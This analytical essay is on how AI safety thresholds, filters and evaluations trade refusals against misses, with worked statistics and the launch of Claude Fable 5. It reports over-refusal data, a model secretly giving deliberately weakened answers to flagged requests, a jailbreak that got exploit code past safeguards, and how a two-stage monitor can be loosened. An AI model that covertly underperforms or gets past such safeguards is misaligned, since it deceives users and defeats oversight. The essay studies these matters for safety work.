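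Later releases have moved in different directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved its responses, but deployments without those instructions lack that protection. In cybersecurity tests in a coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as its predecessor, and Anthropic reported high rates of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

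When over-refusal is below 1%, an ordinary test can show little further improvement. The table of contents of another Anthropic system card lists harder versions of both the harmful and the harmless tests. Developers need both, because if only the harmless prompts become harder, over-refusal will appear to worsen while failures to refuse harmful requests stay hidden, and the next round of tuning will favour answering.

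### Rewarding the answer instead of the refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, which works poorly when the same information could serve harmless or harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained this way, answered in full when the question sounded like engineering but refused when slightly different wording made the same request sound suspicious.

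OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method called safe completions. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without dangerous detail, or decline and suggest an alternative. Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, and training multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or pointing to a safer option. Suppose detailed instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The product is 0 for the instructions and 0.6 for the guidance. If a developer instead added the scores and gave helpfulness three times the weight of safety, the instructions would score 3 and the guidance 2.8. Multiplication prevents this because an answer with a safety score of 0 always has a product of 0, however helpful it is.

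An answer with a minor violation, however, can score higher than the fully safe guidance. If it scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, it gets 0.7 overall. How strict the method is depends on the model that does the scoring, as with the cost limit that Dai and colleagues set.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and giving them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, the safe-completion model was both safer and more helpful. On clearly harmless prompts it was slightly more helpful and about equally safe. On malicious prompts its safe responses scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model gave a bare refusal. The two models were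 about equally safe on malicious prompts overall, but the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on requests about illicit behaviour.

This is good evidence of a better trade-off curve, but OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that did not meaningfully help someone cause harm. The automatic graders scored safety against OpenAI's policies, and a more permissive policy can make a more permissive model look safe.

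As a check, human reviewers who never saw the policy made 2,000 comparisons of responses to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. The proportion they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. The gap between GPT-5 and o3 was larger, but those models differ in much more than their safety training.

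Neither comparison reports a conventional over-refusal rate, and such a rate could make this method look better than it is. If a chemistry teacher asks a harmless question and receives only general guidance, a detector that looks for refusals will count the response as an answer. The helpfulness ratings are more informative because they can be lower when a response leaves out useful detail.

TARS aims for the same improvement by training the model to reason about ambiguous requests before answering. Its reasoning averaged 290 tokens (short pieces of text) on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues compared TARS with three other training methods, using the same prompts and similar amounts of computing. They measured how well the models resisted four kinds of attack and how often they answered harmless XSTest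 prompts. For a given level of refusal, TARS let the fewest attacks through. Compared with its own starting point, however, the model became safer but somewhat less helpful during the reinforcement learning stage.

Relying on reasoning also creates a weakness. Under one attack, the model did not finish its reasoning in almost a third of responses. It resisted the attack in 83.8% of those cases, compared with 92.8% when it finished.

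### The safety tax

Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics and science as well as cause needless refusals, and either problem can push a developer to cut back on it. Researchers call the loss in ability the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured large losses in a 32-billion-parameter model after safety training on 1,000 examples. The examples were either short refusals with almost no reasoning or longer reasoned responses from the SafeChain dataset.

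| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points but left nearly a third of the answers harmful. A team under pressure to lead on reasoning tests would be tempted to choose SafeChain or to shorten the safety training.

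However, a large loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee much safety. On another model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on one science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The large loss from short refusals is probably due in large part to their format, since the examples taught a reasoning model to stop thinking after a few fixed words.

Later methods have greatly reduced the harm that safety training does to reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained five models on examples that reason through a written safety policy. Average safety rose by 40 percentage points and average reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1, though the largest model's reasoning accuracy rose by 1.3. InvThink raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average reasoning score from 0.61 to 0.63, while ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered it to 0.56. Kim, Kim and colleagues caution that these scores come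 from a single training run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods it reviewed still reduced performance slightly.

A team that looks only at reasoning scores can end up choosing a much less safe model for a small gain in reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 SafeChain examples. It averaged 60.6% on reasoning and gave unsafe responses to 33% of harmful prompts. The version trained on their own data averaged 57.4% on reasoning and gave unsafe responses to 7% of harmful prompts.

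## Classifier thresholds and default filter levels in products

A safety classifier's threshold is the danger score above which the product blocks or reroutes a request. An engineer can change it in minutes, and the new value applies to every user at once. This is easier than changing what the model has learned to refuse, which takes more training.

### How a threshold trades one error for the other

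Suppose a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution centred on 0 for harmless requests and one centred on 2 for harmful requests, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distributions overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. With the threshold at 1, 15.9% of harmless requests score above it and become false positives, and 15.9% of harmful requests score below it and become misses.

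Users complain about false positives, so the team moves the threshold to 2. The team may also train a better classifier that gives harmful requests higher scores.

| Classifier | Threshold | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (harmful requests average 2) | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Original | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| Slightly better (harmful requests average 2.5) | 2 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
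| Much better (harmful requests average 3) | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

All three changes cut false positives by about 86%, but they affect misses differently. Misses more than triple with the original classifier and stay the same with the much better one. With the slightly better classifier, misses nearly double because the team raised the threshold by more than the improvement could offset.

Counting everything the classifier blocks doesn't help either when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. The original classifier at a threshold of 1 blocks about 158,700 requests, including 84 harmful ones. The much better classifier at a threshold of 2 blocks about 22,800, also including 84 harmful ones, so it blocks 85.6% fewer requests in total. A classifier that blocked as many harmless requests as the better one but caught no harmful ones would block 85.7% fewer.

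The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. For the original classifier, the threshold with the lowest total cost is:

t = 1 + ½ · ln(N / M)

Here N is the number of harmless requests for each harmful one, and M is the number of false positives that would be as bad as one miss. If N is 10,000, a threshold of 1 is best when M is 10,000, and a threshold of 2 is best when M is about 1,350. A team that raises the threshold from 1 to 2 is acting as if a miss is about one-seventh as bad as before, whether or not anyone has said so.

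If a miss is as bad as a million false positives, the best threshold is about −1.3, which blocks 90% of harmless requests. So a filter that seems absurdly broad to users can be reasonable when the harm is catastrophic and the classifier is mediocre.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs).

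Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions out of fear of biological weapons. That fear was based partly on an exercise in which teams of biologists used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace most world-class experts but could probably help a well-resourced team develop a new biological weapon.

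Anthropic said it had put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner. It later wrote that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

The effect of a false positive depended on how the user accessed the model. In the Claude apps, a flagged question went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal with a stated reason unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

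Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, also complained, calling the release exciting but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The blogger thezvi defended the safeguards in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He said something like 5% of ordinary requests set one off, and argued that the practical alternative was to have Opus answer every ordinary request. This is a good argument for launching with a broad filter, but it doesn't settle how far or how fast Anthropic should narrow it afterwards.

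Rerouting also adds a second safety setting, the choice of fallback model. Anthropic's rule was to use the most recent Opus model, so by August flagged biology questions went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. On a virology knowledge test that Anthropic published in September, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.221. On that test, at least, a flagged user lost little capability. Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable's level of biological ability, which longer tasks may show better than a multiple-choice test. Anthropic also runs narrower bioweapons classifiers on all its recent frontier models. Even so, a stronger fallback model makes the same classifier less protective without any change to its threshold.

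### The safeguard that users could not see

When the classifier for frontier AI development flagged a request, such as one for help with infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users discovered this within hours from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the practice would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

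AI researchers reacted angrily, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

Anthropic reversed the policy a day after launch and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for ways around it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, which let the company ship quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic now called this the wrong trade-off and said flagged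 requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for cybersecurity and biology.

Users could not check the claim that there were very few false positives. Someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a classifier weakened it or the model did badly, so a hidden safeguard produces almost no complaints however often it is wrong. Making the safeguard visible did not remove the restriction, and Anthropic warned that false positives might rise as it refined its classifiers. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the category.

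### A tightening in July and a cut in August

The next change made the filters stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Their report led the US government to place export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier.

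According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic said this classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much.

In August Anthropic made the opposite change. It announced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks but gave no figure for misses. In both months, the company published a figure only for the error it had reduced.

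According to the August announcement, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described many harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them. After experts inside and outside the company commented, Anthropic wrote new training data based on the new rules and retrained the classifier. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug research.

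Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. "Generally" could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%. Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the classifier's boundary moving toward the dangerous end of the range but crossing only a safety margin of content that is very likely harmless. The diagram shows what Anthropic intended and has no data points.

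Much of the 85% probably came from correcting over-caution, because a filter that blocks questions about blood tests blocks a lot of harmless traffic. But a classifier that stops almost all biology questions misses almost no dangerous ones, so the change could barely reduce misses and could easily increase them. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. At launch, disguising a dangerous question as a medical one gained an attacker little, because Fable 5 rerouted most medical questions too. After August, the disguise could work if the classifier failed to detect it.

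The invented bell curves can't fill this gap, because they are no guide to the miss rate of Anthropic's classifier.

### What later system cards add

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it said had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Axios reported at the launch that interventions on medical and biology questions would fall by 85%, which appears to repeat the August figure rather than describe a second cut. The biology chapter of the September system card covers the model's capabilities. The card has a section on how much harmful cyber activity the classifiers catch, but its table of contents lists no equivalent for biology. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the biology safeguards as strong and pointed researchers to a verification programme through which they can apply for access to Mythos.

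Programmes like that one can reduce false positives without changing the threshold for everybody. If vetting makes harmful requests a hundred times rarer in a group of users, the best threshold for that group rises from 1 to about 3.3 under the formula above, even though a miss is judged to be just as bad as before. The benefit depends on the vetting, because any attacker who gets through faces a much weaker filter.

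Anthropic has published much more about its cybersecurity safeguard, which works in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Using two stages keeps false positives low, but a harmful request gets through if either stage fails to flag it. For example, if each stage caught 95% of the harmful requests it saw (an invented rate), the pair would catch about 90%. A developer can therefore loosen the system by sending less traffic to the second stage, without changing that stage's threshold.

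Anthropic measured recall, the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag, and Fable 5.1's classifiers scored 100% on the company's test. This is useful evidence, and the equivalent figure is missing for biology. But a perfect score can't show whether a somewhat looser threshold would have done as well, and recall covers only what the rules currently count as harmful.

Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not allow at launch. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers, who often lack the source code, are more likely to need it. Recall can stay perfect after a change like this because requests that Anthropic has decided to allow no longer count as misses. In this case, Anthropic disclosed the new permission and gave a reason for it, so readers can judge the decision.

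The new classifiers also blocked much less defensive coding work than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic said it had deliberately kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable. A miss can do more harm when the model is more capable, so keeping the old threshold would have meant accepting more risk.

The margin measurably lowers performance on harmless tasks. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, although the two are the same model and the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Since only the safeguards differ, this is an unusually clean measurement of how much false positives reduce performance. A rival's customers can see the gap in a table of results, but no benchmark shows the attacks that the same safeguards prevented.

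### Filter levels that customers set

Anthropic chooses Fable's thresholds itself. Other providers set a default filter level and let the businesses that build on their models change it within limits. The documented settings below date from late 2025, and providers revise them.

| Service | What the level is based on | Levels on offer | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | Probability that content is unsafe | Off, or block at high, medium or low probability and above | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models |
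| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI filters | Severity of the content | Block at high, medium or low severity and above | Medium and above |
| OpenAI's image generation API | OpenAI's own moderation standard | "auto" or the less restrictive "low" | "auto" |

"Medium" means different things in the first two rows. Google's filter scores how likely content is to be unsafe, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score high, while a response with a small chance of containing something terrible scores low. Microsoft's filter scores how severe the content is. A business that switched from one to the other and kept the level at "medium" would therefore be applying a different limit.

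A default of "off" leaves some safeguards in place. Gemini models still decline many requests because of their training, and Google keeps some protections, such as those against child abuse material, that customers can't switch off. Microsoft lets customers move freely between its three filter levels but requires approval before they turn the filters off.

A default is a safety setting because it decides the level for every customer who never chooses one. If 900 of the 1,000 businesses using a filter have never changed its level, a provider that changes the default loosens or tightens the filter for all 900, and none of them has a record of a decision. Google's earlier Gemini models by default blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being harmful. A developer whose code never mentioned the filter would have gone from that level to no blocking by upgrading to a newer model.

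With OpenAI's "auto" setting, the customer's code specifies only the label, and OpenAI decides how strict the filter is. Other labels share this weakness to a lesser degree, since a provider can retrain the classifier that determines what counts as "medium".

Customers who choose their own filter level have the same uneven evidence as the provider, and usually less of it. A small business hears from users whose harmless requests the filter blocked, but it probably has no set of dangerous prompts to test how many the filter misses. The provider is better placed to measure both kinds of error at each level. Customers who had those figures would know what each level lets through before choosing one.

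### Letting software choose the guardrails

Developers can choose safety settings by automated search instead of guesswork. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) used a search program to tune the safeguards around a finished model, the small open-weight Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each of four safety instructions could be on or off, and a classifier that estimates the probability of harm could run in one of three modes, giving 48 configurations.

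The "strict" filter was more permissive than the "mild" one. The mild filter replaced an answer with a refusal when the estimated probability of harm reached 0.5, while the strict filter did so only at 0.8. Anyone who switched from mild to strict to tighten the filter would have loosened it.

Abdulkadir tested every configuration on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts, and measured how long each answer took. These are the results with none of the four safety instructions switched on:

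| Filter | Malware attacks that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts with a reply flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| "Strict" (blocks at 0.8) | 38% | 90% | 32% |
| "Mild" (blocks at 0.5) | 44% | 90% | 22% |

The classifier added about a tenth of a second to answers that took seven to nine seconds, so speed was little reason to leave it out. In the published results, the measured success rate of jailbreaks was at least 88% in every configuration.

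Abdulkadir then gave the choice to Optuna, a program that looks for good settings without trying them all. It minimised a weighted score:

score = 0.4 · malware + 0.4 · jailbreak + 0.1 · harmless prompts flagged + 0.1 · time

The search tried 24 configurations on ten prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on the full sets. It found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time.

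This shows that a search program can efficiently find settings that score well on this formula. It is much weaker evidence that those settings were safe. The same classifier both filtered the answers and judged them, so any kind of harm it could not recognise would pass the filter and go uncounted in the results, as Abdulkadir acknowledges. The samples were also small. With one of the malware instructions switched on, adding the 0.8 filter raised the measured malware rate from 48% to 54%, although a filter that only replaces answers with refusals should not produce more malware. Differences of that size between configurations are probably noise, and a search that tests ten prompts at a time can measure rates only in steps of ten percentage points.

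The judging may have distorted the results further. The classifier scores the prompt and reply together. If it counted any score of 0.5 or above as harmful, the mild filter had already replaced every such answer with a stock refusal. The remaining "successful" jailbreaks would then be refusals that the classifier flagged because the prompt looked dangerous, and the true success rate under that filter could be far below 90%.

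The measure for harmless prompts creates a worse problem for tuning. Abdulkadir uses it as a stand-in for over-refusal, but it counts replies that the classifier flags as harmful, and refusals usually aren't flagged. Without a filter, the classifier flagged 42% of the replies to harmless prompts. The mild filter would have turned roughly that share into refusals, yet the measure improved to 22%. A score that includes this measure therefore penalises refusing innocent users only through any effect the refusals have on the other three terms, so a program that minimises the score could leave over-refusal uncorrected.

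A company would more likely make the opposite mistake, because it has plenty of data on annoyed users and little on successful attacks. If it raised the weight on blocked harmless requests from 0.1 to 0.5, the program would quickly find looser filters without anyone proposing a lower threshold. The weights in the score would then be the most important safety setting in the system. Automatic tuning at least requires someone to write these weights down, which most hand-tuning does not. Abdulkadir chose the weights by hand and suggests that a real product should treat attack rates and helpfulness as separate goals, or put a fixed limit on some of them. A fixed limit on the measured miss rate would still let the program reduce false positives, but only within that limit.

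## How choosing among many runs weakens an unchanged limit

A limit on harmful answers protects users only if the released version actually meets it, and the company has to judge that from a test of limited size. Suppose the limit is 1% and a team trains 50 versions of a model, each of which answers 2% of dangerous prompts harmfully. The team tests each version on 200 prompts and passes any that gives two harmful answers or fewer.

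Each version gives four harmful answers on average, but the count varies by chance, and about 24% of the time it is two or fewer. About 12 of the 50 versions therefore pass, and the team releases the most capable of them. Its measured rate is within the limit, and the limit has not changed, but the model gives users harmful answers at twice the permitted rate. On a fresh test of 2,000 prompts, it would have less than one chance in a thousand of scoring 1% or below.

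The same test would have worked fairly well on a single version, failing it 76% of the time. With ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is 93%, and with 50 it is almost certain that one will. The last two figures assume that the versions pass or fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same prompts, they will more often pass or fail together, but each version will still have a 24% chance of passing.

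Picking the most capable version that passes makes things worse when the less safe versions are also more capable. Suppose 25 versions have a true rate of 0.5%, and the other 25 have a true rate of 2% and higher capability scores. About 23 of the safe versions pass, along with about six of the unsafe ones. Although most of the passing versions are safe, the team will almost always release an unsafe one because those score higher on capability.

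### Searching until a model looks fair

Social scientists call this problem p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that reaches statistical significance. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes the same problem in tests for discrimination. A developer searches many models for one that looks fair on a particular sample, but the fairness does not carry over to the people the model is used on. This can happen on purpose or by accident.

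Black and colleagues trained four kinds of model to make lending predictions, using a method meant to shrink the gap between the rates of favourable predictions for men and women. They repeated the training on ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of any other kind. But on the split where its gap was smallest, it had a gap of 6.7 points while the other three had gaps of 8.4 to 12.8, so anyone who saw only that split would have chosen logistic regression as the fairest.

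Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that changing how a single model is evaluated can also change its fairness score a lot, so a developer doesn't need a second model to get a different score.

Searching widely is still worthwhile, because it turns up better models as well as ones that score well by luck. But because of that luck, it is a mistake to use the scores from the search as evidence about the winner. American law can also give firms a reason to search. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a firm can be liable if a less discriminatory practice would have served its business equally well. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a way for firms to show that they have searched enough.

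The range of a search can mislead too. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier with several optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal values. When they tuned only the learning rate, a simple optimiser, SGD, beat a more elaborate one, Adam. The advantage disappeared when they also tuned an Adam setting previously left at its default. Statistical significance did not prevent the contradiction, because a significance test accounts only for noise between the runs somebody did. Comparisons of safety methods have the same weakness. For example, Sootla and colleagues searched for good settings for their own method but left a rival's at the defaults.

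Cooper and colleagues suggest drawing settings at random, dividing the runs into groups, and accepting a conclusion only if the groups agree. They repeated the optimiser comparison with 200 runs for each optimiser and resampled the results 10,000 times. About 79% of the resamples contradicted the claim that SGD was better. A researcher would therefore reject the claim if they required 75% agreement, but draw no conclusion if they required 80%. Cooper and colleagues also ask researchers to state how they chose their search ranges, which requires no extra runs.

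### Using the same safety test again

A safety test becomes less informative each time a team uses it to decide what to change. Suppose a model answers 4 of 200 test prompts harmfully. The team reads those four prompts, adds similar ones to the training data, and gets a perfect score when it runs the test again. If the model has learned only to handle those prompts and close variants, it will still answer about 2% of new prompts harmfully.

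Hiding the prompts from the team slows overfitting but doesn't stop it. A team that keeps every change that improves the score and drops every change that lowers it will gradually fit the model to the hidden prompts without reading them. Black and colleagues point to earlier work in which many models overfitted a test set that their developers could not see. They recommend replacing hidden sets regularly or using several. Developers who replace a set should also run the previous model on the new one, because a better score could otherwise mean either that the model is safer or that the test is easier.

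### Small changes that add up

Suppose a company accepts any update whose rate of harmful answers is at most 10% above the previous version's rate. After ten such updates, the rate could be 2.6 times the original, even though every update followed the rule. A company can also combine several changes in a single release, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update, where each change had looked beneficial on its own.

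When each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one, a series of approvals can end with a much worse drug. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Their rule required an update to improve one measure and let the other fall by up to 5 points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell.

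When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates over 200 rounds. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, so the share of sick patients the software missed rose by about a third. Specificity fell by almost as much. A stricter policy, which required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, approved about one update and kept sensitivity at 0.778.

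Comparing updates only with the first version worked about as well in that simulation, but it failed in another, where the updates improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The first version had a sensitivity of only 0.697, so later versions could lose much of the software's gains and still beat it. Sensitivity ended at 0.749 under that policy and at 0.799 under the one that checked every approved version.

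The stricter policy approves good updates more slowly. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the period was 0.753, compared with 0.771 for the rule based only on the last version, although both ended at about 0.80. Feng and colleagues concede that the stricter policy cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years.

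Comparing a version with a much earlier one, rather than with the one just before it, also takes fewer test prompts, because larger changes are easier to detect. A company would need well over 100,000 prompts for each version to reliably tell a rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1%, but only about a thousand to tell 1.0% from 2.6%.

### How training settings and judges move the score

All of this assumes that somebody can count harmful answers correctly. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, examined how much the count depends on choices that developers rarely think of as safety settings. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on five harmless datasets. For each pair of model and dataset, they tried four combinations of settings and tested the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 20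 versions of each pair and 400 in all. The tests used 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks, and the answers were judged mainly by Llama Guard 3, an automated safety classifier.

They then repeated the exercise with SafeLoRA, a modification of the fine-tuning method that is meant to preserve safety, and picked a version of each pair in two ways. One choice was the version with the highest accuracy on its task and the other was the version with the fewest harmful answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the prompts before fine-tuning:

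| Task | Most accurate version: accuracy | Most accurate version: harmful answers | Safest version: accuracy | Safest version: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 67.8% | 3.2% | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Science with reasoning | 69.9% | 6.7% | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| Multiple-choice science | 85.6% | 5.2% | 82.8% | 1.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 90.7% | 10.0% | 90.4% | 7.1% |

On the science task with reasoning, a team that chose by accuracy would gain 2.2 points and double the harmful answers. Choosing by safety on the mathematics task would lose 18 points of accuracy while avoiding very little measured harm. A team would have to check both accuracy and safety to tell these cases apart, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that in practice people usually choose these settings by task performance. The harm rates for the safest versions are slightly too low, since each is the lowest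 of 20 measured on the same prompts. But on a test of this size, chance moves a rate of about 3% by only about 0.4 points, so it can't explain most of the gap on the science tasks.

The judge, Llama Guard, caused larger errors. It flagged 27.0% of Qwen3-4B's answers as harmful before fine-tuning, and 48.7% for the most accurate version after ordinary fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. That training teaches a model to reply with a single letter, and the fine-tuned models often replied to harmful requests that way too. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, though a single letter gives no harmful information. It also flagged the reply "FALSE", which a fine-tuned Llama model gave to a prompt asking how to destroy the evidence of a murder. A team that tuned its settings to lower this score could select for fluent replies instead of safe ones.

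The choice of benchmark could reverse a conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench prompts but more on BeaverTails-Intent prompts, so a developer could truthfully report either result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also scored some models with a second judge, which checks whether a reply complies with the request. For the smallest model, the two judges' scores sometimes moved in opposite directions as training went on.

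The experiments tested one family of fine-tuning methods on models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about a leading commercial model. The advice to check whether the replies make sense before scoring their safety applies to any model.

### A safety test that the search never touches

The simplest remedy for selection is to set some test prompts aside until the search is over. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built this into what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is zero or less when behaviour is acceptable, and a tolerated chance of error, δ. The algorithm a, trained on data D, must then satisfy:

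Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

It does so in four steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose a single candidate that should perform well and should also pass the test to come.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour, a value that the true figure will exceed with probability at most δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

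Thomas and colleagues tested this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using algorithms to adjust the rule for calculating insulin doses. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a rule in 200 trials, and it found better rules with one to five months of data. It left the treatment unchanged until it had enough evidence.

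If the team with the 1% limit uses a confidence bound with δ at 5%, a version passes only if it gives at most 12 harmful answers to 2,000 new prompts, instead of the 20 that a plain reading of the limit would allow. A version with a true rate of 2% would practically never pass, but a version with a true rate of 0.8%, which is within the limit, would also fail about four times in five. No version could pass the original test of 200 prompts, because even with no harmful answers the upper bound would be 1.5%.

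The method of calculating the bound matters a lot when harm is rare. Student's t-test, which Thomas and colleagues use, adds a margin based on how much the scores vary. If a team scores each answer 1 for harmful and 0 for safe and finds no harmful answers, the scores don't vary, so the margin is zero and the model appears perfectly safe. Hoeffding's inequality, their other tool, avoids this problem, but it would take about 15,000 prompts without a single harmful answer to establish a rate below 1%. An exact calculation for yes-or-no results gives Kaur's figure of 299 prompts.

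In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied the approach to three small language models. Their algorithm trains a model against a pessimistic cost limit, because repeated evaluation on the training prompts would otherwise make the model look safer than it is, and then tests the model on separate prompts. They prove that the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ.

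"Unsafe" here means that the average score from a learned cost model is too high, so the proof is reliable only to the extent that the model scores harm accurately. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on rankings of which answer is more harmful, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues needed to make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

A held-out test also stops working if the team responds to a failure by trying again. Suppose 20 candidates are all just over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, even with fresh prompts every time. To keep the original guarantee, the team has to count its attempts and make the test stricter accordingly.

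### Testing many settings at once

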